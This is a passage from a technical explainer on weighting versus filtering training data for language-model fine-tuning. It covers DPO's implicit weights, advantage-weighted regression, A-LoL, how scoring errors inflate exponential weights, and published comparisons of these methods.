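However, rescaling within small batches can distort the weights. Suppose a batch contains only the responses scoring 0.30 and 0.05. Dividing by their average gives weights of 1.71 and 0.29. In another batch, the responses scoring 0.95 and 0.80 get weights of 1.09 and 0.91, so the 0.30 response counts for more than the best response in the dataset. Dividing by the dataset average, 0.55, avoids this and gives the 0.30 response a weight of 0.55 and the 0.95 response a weight of 1.73.

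Clipping limits how large any weight can be. With exp(s/0.25), capping each weight at twice the average reduces the top response's share from 47% to 38% and raises the effective sample size from 3.2 to 3.7. But clipping also introduces bias. If the weights were accurate density ratios before clipping, the clipped data no longer matches the target exactly.

A developer can also draw examples with probabilities proportional to their weights instead of multiplying the loss. The average gradient is the same, and little computation goes to examples with weights near zero. But the draws add randomness, and a heavily weighted example may appear several times in quick succession.

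Some samplers also attach a correction weight to each example they draw, so that the average gradient matches that of the original dataset. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) shows that the less often the sampler draws an example, the larger its correction has to be. This correction is useful for speeding up training on clean data, but it defeats the purpose of downweighting noisy data because it restores the influence of the examples the sampler avoids.

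The effect of example weights also depends on the optimizer. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's recent size. Multiplying every example's weight by 10 therefore changes almost nothing, because the estimate grows by the same factor. A single extreme weight is more harmful because it inflates the estimate and shrinks the updates that follow.

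### The weights already inside DPO

Training without explicit weights still gives some examples more influence than others. A loss averaged over all the tokens in a batch gives a 400-token answer ten times the influence of a 40-token one. In DPO, the factor σ(−margin), which comes from differentiating the loss, also weights each pair. At the start of training, all margins are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weights then spread out as the margins change. Suppose that after some training, 90 correctly labelled pairs have a margin of 2 and 10 flipped pairs have a margin of −2. Their weights are 0.12 and 0.88, as given earlier, so the flipped 10% of the data holds 45% of the total weight, and the effective sample size has fallen from 100 to 42. If the margins reach 3 and −3, the flipped pairs hold 69% of the weight.

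Timing matters when counteracting noise. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) analyses labels that flip at random with a fixed probability. Near the start of training, reducing the weight of a suspicious pair fails the paper's test for improvement because it removes more correct information than noise. It passes once the model clearly separates most correct pairs, because flipped labels then supply a growing share of the gradient.

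An explicit weight multiplies the implicit one, so limiting a flipped pair's influence may require a smaller explicit weight than expected. For example, if a flipped pair has a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.3, it still has more than twice the influence of a correct pair with a margin of 2 and a weight of 1 (0.26 against 0.12).

Some methods replace the implicit pattern with a more deliberate one. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes weighted preference optimization, which gives more weight to pairs whose responses the current model is likely to produce. Because these weights depend on the model, the training code has to treat them as constants when it computes gradients. Otherwise training could lower the loss by shrinking the weights instead of improving the answers.

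### When training cancels the weights

Example weights may stop affecting a large network's predictions if it trains for long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected the early predictions. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that the networks classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

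The networks also agreed about individual images. When Byrd and Lipton combined nine runs for each weighting, an average of 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label. Single runs that differed only in their random seed agreed 78% of the time. The weights made no meaningful difference even when 5% of the labels were flipped, because the networks could fit the flipped labels too. Removing examples from one class did change the predictions noticeably.

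The reason lies in the shape of the loss. When a margin m is large, the logistic loss is close to exp(−m), and

w × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the margin. This shift is large when margins are around 2 but negligible when they reach several hundred. A network that already classifies every example correctly can keep lowering its loss by increasing all the margins, and the weights matter less as the margins grow.

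*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that for a linear model able to fit every label, the weights change the speed of training but not the decision boundary it approaches. If the model cannot fit every label, the weights do change the final solution, because they affect which errors it makes. In the first case, the error bound for convergence to the common boundary shrinks only as 1/log t after t steps, so weights can matter for a long time in practice. *Contextures* (2025) extends the result to methods that change the weights during training.

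In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four classes of images, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without loss weights, the network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With loss weights inversely proportional to class size, it made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training eventually reached the same solution.

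Early stopping therefore preserves the effect of the weights. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restores some of this effect by preventing the margins from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the weighting then depends on an unrelated setting, so a weight of 10 no longer has a definite meaning. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help in their experiments. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) instead changes the loss to one that falls as a power of the margin. With a loss of 1/m, where m is the margin, a weight of 4 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 4, however large the margin is.

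Most alignment fine-tuning probably stops too early for the effect of the weights to disappear. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune it for three or four passes through the data, but models trained with extreme weights took more than 100 passes for their predictions to settle.

Direct tests on recent language models are scarce, but the short training runs of Liang and colleagues are consistent with this. They fine-tuned two models on a set of 100,000 instructions and, after 100 ordinary steps, began recalculating each example's weight from its loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mistral-7B scored 42.9% with weighting and 39.4% without it, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 45.3% with weighting and 31.9% without it. The runs covered about 1,600 steps of eight examples each, roughly an eighth of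 the data, so the models could not have memorised all of it.

Low weights give less protection in long DPO runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that the DPO loss can keep raising margins when the model can fit nearly all the labels. A flipped pair with a weight of 0.05 may then have little effect in the first pass but be memorised after many. A developer can check for this by tracking the average loss on low-weight examples separately. If it falls almost as far as the loss on full-weight examples, the weights are no longer keeping the model from fitting the low-weight examples. A hard filter avoids this problem because the model never trains on the discarded examples.

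### Learning the weights from trusted data

Learned weights need some constraint beyond a fixed total. The estimated drop in validation loss is a weighted sum over examples, so it is largest when all the weight is on the example with the largest dot product, which would make the effective sample size 1.

Bilevel optimization judges the weights by the fine-tuned model rather than by a single step. An inner problem fine-tunes the model on the weighted data, and an outer problem adjusts the weights to improve the fine-tuned model. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) proves that, under idealised conditions, the best weights exactly cancel the effect of label noise on DPO. In the earlier example, where random flips shrink a true gap of 2 to about 1, labels favouring the better response would need about 2.8 times the weight of labels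 favouring the worse one. Setting that ratio by hand would require already knowing which response is better, so the method has to learn the ratio.

This approach takes a lot of computation because the solution to the inner problem has to be updated for every change in the data weights. In *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026) treat fine-tuning as a black box, change one weight at a time and observe how the resulting model changes. Adjusting 1,000 weights once takes 1,001 fine-tuning results, so the method is better suited to weighting a few data sources than to weighting every example. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached a training loss similar to that of methods with full access to the fine-tuning process, though this does not show that the model gives better answers.

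*Filter-then-Weight* (Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2026) combines a hard filter with learned weights at every training step. Instead of scoring each example separately, the method chooses and weights examples together to match their combined gradient to the validation gradient. For the Llama model they tested, each step keeps 8 of 32 candidates.

The filter works greedily. It picks the candidate whose gradient has the largest dot product with the validation gradient, subtracts that candidate's gradient from the target, and repeats with what remains. Suppose the validation gradient is (2, 2) and the candidate gradients are A = (2, 0), B = (1.9, 0) and C = (0, 1). Their dot products with the target are 4, 3.8 and 2, so a filter that keeps the two largest would choose A and B, which point the same way. The greedy filter chooses A first, which leaves (0, 2) as the target. B's dot product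 is now 0 and C's is 2, so it chooses C next.

The second stage finds the weights that minimise

‖validation gradient − Σ wᵢ × gradientᵢ‖² + λ × Σ wᵢ², with every wᵢ ≥ 0

This is a non-negative least squares problem with an added penalty that discourages large and uneven weights. In the example, with λ at zero, the solution gives A a weight of 1 and C a weight of 2. This matches the target exactly, which no weighting of A and B could do.

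If the weights could be negative, two nearly identical gradients could get large weights of opposite sign. To reach a target of (0, 1) from (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the solver would give the first a weight of −10 and the second +10. This would match the target exactly, but training would push the model hard away from one example and hard towards a near-copy of it. A small error in either gradient would also change the weights greatly. For example, if the second gradient were (1, 0.05), the weights would be −20 and +20. When weights must be non-negative, the original two gradients get weights of 0 and about 0.1. When Wang and colleagues removed this requirement, training diverged within a few hundred steps.

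They tested the method with about 270,000 instructions and a budget of 5% of the data. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TyDiQA, a set of questions in 11 languages. It gives F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100, and their standard deviations across random seeds.

| Method | Best score during training | Score at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
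| Filter only, raw gradients | 47.0 ± 1.4 | 47.0 ± 1.4 |
| Filter and weights, raw gradients | 46.4 ± 6.1 | 45.7 ± 5.3 |
| Filter only, gradients adjusted for Adam | 47.2 ± 2.6 | 46.9 ± 0.9 |
| Highest-scoring candidates, then weights | 48.7 ± 1.9 | 45.1 ± 1.2 |
| Greedy filter, then weights | 48.9 ± 1.7 | 48.7 ± 2.7 |

Weights calculated from raw gradients lowered the average score and made the results much less stable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with Adam, which rescales gradients before updating the model. Their full method therefore applies Adam's scaling from the previous step to the validation gradient. It scores 1.8 points higher than the filter that uses adjusted gradients, and they present this difference as the benefit of weighting.

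That comparison may not isolate the effect of the weights. The two filter-only versions have the same scores, to two decimal places, as two baselines that rank candidates one at a time. If they are those baselines, none of the ablations uses the greedy filter without weights, and some or all of the 1.8 points could come from greedy selection. With a filter that simply takes the highest-scoring candidates, adding weights raised the best score by 1.5 points but lowered the final one by 1.8. All these differences are also small compared with the variation between seeds. The experiment supports choosing varied examples before weighting them more strongly than it supports the weights themselves.

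### Weighting individual tokens

A single weight for a whole response is crude if only part of the response is wrong. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) divides recent methods that weight individual tokens into those that use the probability the model gave the correct token and those that use the model's uncertainty about the next token. Using either measure alone can put too much weight on tokens that are noisy or that a synonym could replace.

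PORT applies the idea to preference pairs. It ranks the probabilities of all the tokens in a batch, then compares the rank of each token in the chosen response with that of the token at the same position in the rejected one. If the rejected token ranks much higher, PORT takes this as a sign of noise and gives that position less weight. The weights enter the margin itself:

token weight = 1.5 × exp(−0.3 × (rank of rejected token − rank of chosen token))

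Ranks run from 0 to 1, so the weights can vary only between 1.1 and 2.0, which is much milder than the exponential weightings above. Zhu and colleagues prove that the ideal version of their rule approaches equal weights at one extreme of its steepness and a hard filter at the other.

With 30% of the labels flipped, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model had a win rate of 67.6% after PORT, 64.8% after the best filtering method tested, and 56.8% after plain DPO. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, PORT and that filtering method were practically equal, at 53.6% and 53.8%. Some of the gain over plain DPO may not come from picking out noisy tokens, since the factor of 1.5 alone is equivalent to raising DPO's β by half.

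## Weighting by advantage

Advantage weighting weights a response by how much better it is than usual for its prompt, whereas the weights so far depend on how good the response is. Its formula is derived from a stated goal instead of a developer's choice of curve. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) developed the method for simulated robots. The method builds on reward-weighted regression, a 2007 algorithm that imitates recorded actions and weights each one by exp(reward/β). The same derivation works if the action is a whole response to a prompt.

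### Deriving the weight

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action. A language model is a policy whose actions are responses. A dataset also has a policy, μ, where μ(y) is the probability that the people or models who produced the data would answer a prompt with response y. Nobody knows μ, but the dataset is a sample from it.

The developer wants a new policy π with a high expected advantage that stays close to μ, because the rewards say little about responses unlike those in the data. For one prompt, the goal is to maximise

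Σ π(y) × A(y) − β × Σ π(y) × log(π(y)/μ(y))

where A(y) is the advantage of response y. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from μ, and β sets the price of moving. The probabilities must also sum to one, a condition that a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces. Setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero gives

A(y) − β × log(π(y)/μ(y)) − β − λ = 0

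and solving for π(y) gives the target policy

π*(y) = μ(y) × exp(A(y)/β) / Z

where Z = Σ μ(y) × exp(A(y)/β) makes the probabilities sum to one. DPO starts from a similar solution, with the reference model in place of μ.

The model then has to learn this target. Minimising the KL divergence between π* and the model's probabilities p amounts to minimising

−Σ π*(y) × log p(y) = −Σ μ(y) × [exp(A(y)/β)/Z] × log p(y)

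A sum weighted by μ is an average over the dataset, so the developer doesn't need to know μ. Each example contributes its ordinary log-likelihood loss, multiplied by exp(A/β)/Z. In *AWAC*, Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) use the same derivation for robots and stress that it keeps the new policy close to the data without separately modelling how the data arose. This suits crowd data, since modelling the habits of hundreds of contributors would be hard.

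Peng and colleagues drop Z in the last step, which leaves

loss = −exp(A/β) × log p(y)

### What β controls

Suppose that 20% of the responses to a prompt have a reward of 0.8 and the rest have 0.4. The expected reward is 0.48, so the advantages are +0.32 and −0.08. With β at 10, the target policy gives the higher-reward responses 21% of the probability, almost the same as in the data. Their share rises to 27% with β at 1, 55% at 0.25 and 93% at 0.1.

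As β grows very large, every weight approaches 1 and the method becomes plain imitation. As β approaches zero, the target puts all its probability on the best response to each prompt. Without Z, however, a response's influence also depends on the advantages of responses to other prompts. A very small β then gives nearly all the influence to the few largest advantages in the whole dataset, and a prompt whose best response is only slightly above average has almost no effect on training.

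Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, found advantage-weighted training somewhat unstable on language models and attributed this to the highly variable gradients the weights produce. They instead train the model by plain imitation and use the advantages only when it generates text. At each step, they add a multiple of each candidate token's estimated advantage to its log-probability, then renormalize the probabilities. This targets the same kind of distribution, μ × exp(A/β), without weighting any training example, but it requires running a second network alongside the language model during generation.

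### What the baseline adds

A response's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, which is the expected reward for that prompt. Suppose the model averages a reward of 0.4 on a hard prompt and 0.9 on an easy one. A response to the hard prompt with a reward of 0.6 has an advantage of +0.2, and a response to the easy prompt with a reward of 0.8 has an advantage of −0.1. A cut-off at a reward of 0.7 would discard the first response, which the model could learn from, and keep the second, which is worse than what the model usually writes. Weighting by exp(reward/0.25) gives the second response 2.2 times the weight of the first, whereas weighting by exp(advantage/0.25) gives the first 3.3 times the weight of the second.

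Only differences between the baselines of different prompts matter, since subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the ratios between exponential weights unchanged.

The baseline would not matter if the method kept Z, because subtracting a prompt's baseline would multiply exp(A/β) and Z by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. Without Z, the baseline is a rough substitute that stops easy prompts from dominating just because all their responses have high rewards. DPO does not need this substitute because Z cancels within each preference pair, but a dataset with one response per prompt has no such pairs. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) instead estimates Z from the examples in each training batch.

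If the dataset has several responses per prompt, the developer can divide each exponential weight by the sum of the weights for that prompt, as *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) does. Every prompt then has the same total weight. With a single response per prompt, this division always gives a weight of 1, so the developer has to predict the baseline instead.

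The usual predictor is a value function, a network that estimates the expected reward from the prompt. Training it on squared error pushes its prediction towards the average reward. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) adds a value head, a small output layer on the language model itself, and trains both together. This head makes a new estimate at every token, so the advantage can change partway through a text.

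An error in a prompt's baseline shifts the weight of every response to that prompt. For example, if the value function overestimates the expected reward on medical questions by 0.1 and β is 0.25, the weights of all responses to those questions fall by about a third.

Even with a correct baseline, advantage weighting can favour bad responses. A response with a reward of 0.3 on a prompt where the model averages 0.1 has the same advantage, +0.2, as the good answer to the hard prompt above. If a reward of 0.3 means that the response helps with a crime in slightly less detail than usual, the developer should not train on it. If some content is unacceptable however it compares with the model's average, advantage weighting also needs a minimum reward.

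### A-LoL, a filter with weights above it

Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL), which Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, designed for language models, combines a hard filter with continuous weights. It treats each response as a single action with one reward, and works in five steps:

1. Train a model on the dataset by plain imitation, then freeze a copy as the reference model.
2. Have the reference model answer a set of validation prompts, score the answers with a reward model, and train a value head on the frozen model to predict those rewards.
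3. Compute the advantage of every training example, which is its own reward minus the value head's prediction for its prompt.
4. Delete every example whose advantage is not positive.
5. Sample the remaining examples with probability proportional to their advantage, and multiply the gradient of each one's log-likelihood loss by its advantage and by a clipped importance ratio.

Here the baseline is the reward expected from the reference model, so the filter keeps only responses that should score higher than the reference model's responses do on average. In the main experiment, the filter removed about a third of the examples.

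The cut-off at zero is less abrupt than an ordinary filter's because the weights just above it are also close to zero. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, studied a filter that gives every positive advantage a weight of 1. Many of the advantages in their robot data were so small that randomness in the estimates decided their sign, and each change of sign fully included or excluded an example. In A-LoL, an example whose estimated advantage changes from −0.01 to +0.01 gains very little influence.

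However, the weights rise steeply at higher advantages. An example's advantage affects both how often it appears and how strongly it counts, so the example's average influence is proportional to its advantage squared. Four examples with advantages of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would have an effective sample size of 2.6 if weighted by advantage, but only 1.7 if weighted by its square.

The filter also relies on a value head trained on little data. Baheti and colleagues used one sampled answer to each of only 280 validation prompts to train the head for a dataset of 143,000 examples. A topic that makes up 1% of the prompts would appear about three times. If the rewards on that topic have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of three has a standard error of 0.17, nearly as large as the advantage in the worked example. The head can generalize from similar prompts, but if it overestimates the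 expected reward for a rare topic, the filter will delete good responses on it.

The importance ratio is the response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model. It comes from the gradient of the expected reward, which a developer can write as

Σ p_ref(y) × reward(y) × [p(y)/p_ref(y)] × gradient of log p(y)

A-LoL replaces the reward with the advantage and treats the training responses as samples from the reference model, since that model was trained to imitate them. It also weights each response by its probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the reference model. This ratio starts at 1 and grows for responses that the model being trained has become more likely to write. DPO's built-in weighting does roughly the opposite, giving more weight to pairs the model ranks incorrectly.

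Like the density ratios described earlier, the ratio for a whole response is a product over its tokens and can change quickly. Baheti and colleagues clip it to between 0.1 and 1.9 because training broke down without clipping. But 66% of the ratios were above the upper limit and 23% were below the lower one, so most examples received one of only two values. A variant that computes and clips a separate ratio for each token reached the limits less often. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses stabilised probability ratios to weight each token's loss when preparing a model for reinforcement learning.

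*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) avoids the ratio by using the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u. Substituting the ratio for u shows that, for non-negative rewards, imitation weighted by reward raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact when the ratio is 1 and loosens as the model changes (a ratio of 3 is replaced by 1 + log 3, or about 2.1). *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies similar reasoning to rewards of 0 or 1, for which the weighted loss is imitation of the examples that pass. A hard filter therefore has the same justification from reinforcement learning as continuous weights.

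### How scoring errors become weight

Exponential weights turn random scoring errors into extra weight. Suppose the estimated advantage is the true advantage A plus an error ε, which combines the errors of the reward model and the baseline. The weight becomes

exp((A + ε)/β) = exp(A/β) × exp(ε/β)

With β at 0.25, an error of +0.3 multiplies the weight by 3.3 and an error of −0.3 multiplies it by 0.3. The errors average to zero, but the two factors average 1.8, because the exponential rises more for a positive error than it falls for an equal negative one. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also uses to explain why the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate.

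If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the inflation has an exact formula. The density of ε is proportional to exp(−ε²/2σ²). Multiplying by exp(ε/β) adds ε/β to the exponent, and completing the square gives

ε/β − ε²/(2σ²) = −(ε − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) + σ²/(2β²)

The first term on the right describes a normal curve of the same width as before, centred on σ²/β instead of zero. The second does not depend on ε, so it gives the average inflation:

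average of exp(ε/β) = exp(σ²/(2β²))

For σ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, this is exp(0.72), or about 2.05. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) uses the same algebra to work out how exponential weighting shifts a distribution of rewards.

Now suppose the scorer is less reliable on responses in a regional dialect, with σ at 0.3 for those and 0.1 for the rest. The inflation is 2.05 for the dialect and 1.08 for the others. If the two groups are equally large and equally good, the dialect gets 65% of the total weight. The extra weight doesn't help the dialect's speakers, because it goes to the responses that the scorer overrates. The weighted average error equals the shift in the curve, σ²/β, which is 0.36 for the dialect and 0.04 for the others.

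The errors also reduce the effective sample size. If all the responses in a group have the same true advantage, it falls to exp(−σ²/β²) of the number of responses, which is 85% for the group with accurate scores but only 24% for the dialect.

The same errors affect other weighting rules differently. The table shows how many times more total weight the noisier group gets, for two groups of equal size and quality. In the middle column, every response has a true advantage of zero. In the last column, the true advantages follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3.

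| Weighting rule | All true advantages zero | True advantages spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = 0.25 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Exponential, capped at 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Positive part of the advantage | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Positive part, squared | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Hard filter at zero | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Peng and colleagues cap their weights to keep gradients from exploding. A low cap also removes nearly all of the inflation here, but it gives the same weight to every response with an estimated advantage above 0.17, where the exponential reaches the cap of 2.

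Positive-part weights equal the advantage when it is positive and zero otherwise. They work well for clearly good responses. With a true advantage of 0.2, scoring errors with σ = 0.3 raise the average weight only to 0.245. When the true advantage is near zero, positive-part weights do worse than exponential weights, because the cutoff removes responses that were scored too low and keeps those that were scored too high. Squaring the weights, as A-LoL in effect does, brings back most of the inflation even when true quality varies widely.

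In this setting, the hard filter keeps the half of each group with positive estimates, but it makes more mistakes on the noisier dialect group. When the true advantages are spread out, 25% of the dialect responses it keeps are actually below average, compared with 10% of the others.

Dividing the weights by their sum for each prompt stops noisy prompts from gaining weight at the expense of others, but errors still distort the weights within a prompt. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) shows that when correct and incorrect answers are scored with errors of at most δ, each weight is wrong by a factor of at most exp(2δ/β). With β at 0.25, errors of up to 0.025 change a weight by at most 22%, while errors of up to 0.3 can change it elevenfold.

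Another remedy is to replace the exponential curve with a straight line. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for training video models, approximates exp(A/β) by 1 + A/β, so that errors with mean zero average out. But when the advantage is below −β, the weight becomes negative and pushes the model away from the response. Noise also has a milder effect on linear weights than on exponential ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that advantages shrink when right-or-wrong rewards flip at random. If a fifth of the rewards flip, the average gap between right and wrong answers falls to 60% of its true size.

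A developer who knows how noisy the scores are can shrink the advantages before weighting. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) multiplies standardised advantages by the estimated correlation between observed and true rewards. For advantages on their original scale, the corresponding factor is the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality. In the spread-out case, that share is 0.5 for the dialect and 0.9 for the other group. After shrinking, exponential weights give the dialect 0.75 times the weight of the other group instead of 1.9 times. The correction overshoots because the other group's more accurate scores identify more responses as clearly excellent, and those get the largest weights. To weight the groups equally, the developer would also have to rescale the weights within each group, which requires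 knowing which group each response belongs to.

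## What direct comparisons have found

Few studies have compared a hard filter with continuous weights on the same model and data, and their results conflict. In two studies from 2023, weighting by reward did worse than filtering. Later work on advantage weighting and on weighted preference pairs favours weights. The largest model in any of these comparisons had 8 billion parameters, and most of the older comparisons used far smaller models.

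### Filters, tags and nearly flat weights

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on models with only 124 million parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens towards one of three goals: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, or writing Python code that follows the standard style guide. An automatic scorer gave every sentence or line of code a reward. The methods included plain imitation, a filter that dropped low-scoring documents, reward-weighted regression, advantage-weighted regression and conditional training.

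Conditional training keeps the bad text but labels it. Korbak and colleagues put a "good" tag before each sentence whose reward reached a cut-off and a "bad" tag before the others. The model learns what kind of text follows each tag, and when it is used, the developer starts its output with the good tag. A good sentence that the scorer wrongly marks as bad can still teach the model facts and grammar, whereas a filter would discard it. A bad sentence wrongly tagged as good does as much harm as one that a filter misses.

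Conditional training cut the average toxicity of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering ranked first or second on alignment for every goal, but on personal information and coding style it moved the model's predictions furthest from those of a larger OpenAI model, which Korbak and colleagues used as a sign of lost capability. Both weighting methods improved alignment only slightly and reduced capability. When the researchers fine-tuned the toxicity models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, average scores were 72.1 for imitation, 71.4 for conditional training, 71.0 for filtering, 66.0 for advantage weighting and 58.2 for reward weighting.

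Code was the exception, with filtering producing fewer style violations than conditional training. Of the methods that use feedback, only filtering matched plain imitation on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, when the model had 100 attempts at each. Conditional training did no better there than filtering or either kind of weighting. So on code, filtering looked best by problems solved but worst by distance from the larger model. The distance measure may exaggerate filtering's disadvantage, because it favours models trained by plain imitation, as the larger model was.

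Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, made a similar comparison by fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters. They scored about 100,000 responses with a reward model and rescaled the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their filtering method kept responses with above-average rewards, and their weighting method weighted each response by exp(reward/5). For conditional training, they wrote each response's reward into the prompt, then asked for a reward of 5.0 when generating answers. GPT-4 graded the answers to 160 questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

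| Method | GPT-4 grade | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning (starting model) | 6.45 | not given |
| Hard filter | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward weighting | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional training | 7.06 | 65 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 7.02 | 730 |

When the researchers ranked the answers by hand, the filter moved above ordinary fine-tuning, but reward weighting was still last.

This is weak evidence against weighting, because the weights were almost equal. If the rewards followed a normal distribution, dividing them by 5 would leave an effective sample size of 96% of the data and raise the weighted average reward by only 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.8 for the filter. The weighted model was effectively imitating the whole dataset, which included responses taken from preference data. Nobody trained a model on that mixture with equal weights, so the drop from 6.45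 to 5.62 may come from the data.

Response length probably affected the results too. When asked whether to prioritise job creation or technological progress, the weighted model answered only "Technological progress", and GPT-4 marked it down for brevity. The human reviewers were looking for rich content and a friendly tone, not accuracy.

### Advantage weighting on crowd data

Baheti and colleagues got better results from A-LoL, which drops responses with negative advantages and weights the rest. For each method, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times on 143,000 conversations from a public dataset of crowd preferences. DPO used both responses in each pair, while the other methods in the table used only the one annotators preferred. A larger reward model scored the results.

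| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 51.9 |
| Weighting by reward | 54.8 |
| A-LoL without the importance ratio | 56.4 |
| A-LoL, main variants | 57.3 to 57.9 |
| DPO | 58.6 |

A-LoL's filter cut its training to 6,093 steps, compared with 9,000 for imitation, so extra training does not explain its lead. The researchers read the 50 responses with the lowest advantages and judged 26 of them unsafe, although annotators had preferred each one to its alternative.

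DPO's small lead over A-LoL may partly reflect length, since its answers averaged 67 tokens and those of the main A-LoL variants averaged 40 to 44. GPT-4 rated DPO's answers more helpful than the dataset's preferred responses in 41% of comparisons, compared with 54% for the basic version of A-LoL. Human judges favored the two methods' answers in 48% and 54% of comparisons, respectively, but with about 130 comparisons for each method, that difference could easily be chance.

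The experiments do not separate the effect of dropping bad responses from the effect of weighting good ones. Moving from reward weighting to the simplest A-LoL variant added 1.6 points but changed both at once. In a further test, the researchers sampled uniformly from all the data and either kept the negative advantages or set them to zero. Setting them to zero worked better, and sampling in proportion to advantage worked better still. But with uniform sampling, about a third of each batch had zero weight and contributed nothing to training, so the gain from proportional sampling may come from having more usable examples in each batch. No run kept the same two-thirds of the data and weighted it equally.

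Baheti and colleagues also trained a 355-million-parameter chatbot on Reddit replies, either 88,000 heavily upvoted ones or 87,000 downvoted ones. Its replies received automatic scores for fluency, safety, engagement, likely upvotes and variety, which added up to a maximum of 5. The best A-LoL variant scored 3.28 when trained on the upvoted replies and 3.18 when trained on the downvoted ones.

The small gap between A-LoL's two scores doesn't show that it recovered from bad data, because imitation had a slightly smaller gap, scoring 2.93 and 2.87 with the two datasets. A better sign of robustness is that A-LoL trained on downvoted replies beat every method that used upvoted replies without advantages, the best of which scored 3.03.

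In a test on factual dialogue, A-LoL was trained on the original dataset, in which only 24% of responses were faithful to their source text. Its summed reward was 2.88, almost the same as the 2.89 from imitating a corrected dataset. The sum hid a gap in faithfulness, on which A-LoL scored 0.91 against 0.99.

An older experiment by Snell and colleagues compares a filter with advantage weights more directly, though on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The model asked questions about a hidden image and lost points for each turn it needed and for each question answered "yes" or "no". Imitation scored −10.85. The best filter, which kept the top 10% of dialogues, scored −7.48. Weighting by exp(advantage/β) scored −5.96 with β at 0.25, but −11.75 with β at 0.125, which was worse than imitation. The weighting also used a value function that looked several turns ahead, which the filter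 did not use.

### Lucky labels

Snell and colleagues offer a reason filtering fails when rewards are noisy. Suppose a dataset contains 100 polite replies that raters never flag as toxic and 100 sarcastic replies that they flag half the time. A filter removes the 50 flagged replies and keeps the other 50 sarcastic ones, so a third of the remaining data is sarcastic. A model that imitates this data will be sarcastic in a third of its replies, and each of those has an even chance of being flagged. A value function instead learns that sarcastic replies have a low average reward, and a model guided by it avoids all of them.

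One paper compared three methods on 4 million Reddit comments, with a reward of 0 for harmless comments, −5 for moderately toxic ones and −10 for highly toxic ones. Imitation averaged −3.51, and a filter that kept only harmless comments averaged −0.74. The paper's own method, implicit language Q-learning, which uses advantages only during generation, scored 0.0. When the researchers randomly relabelled half of the moderately toxic comments as harmless and the other half as highly toxic, the filter's score fell to −1.61, while Q-learning stayed at 0.0.

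Human raters broadly agreed with the automatic scores. They found toxicity in 43 of 159 comments from imitation, 12 of 158 from the filter and none of 164 from Q-learning at its strongest setting. But that setting made the comments less varied. Raters judged a milder setting, which produced 4 toxic comments out of 164, more diverse in 282 of 289 comparisons.

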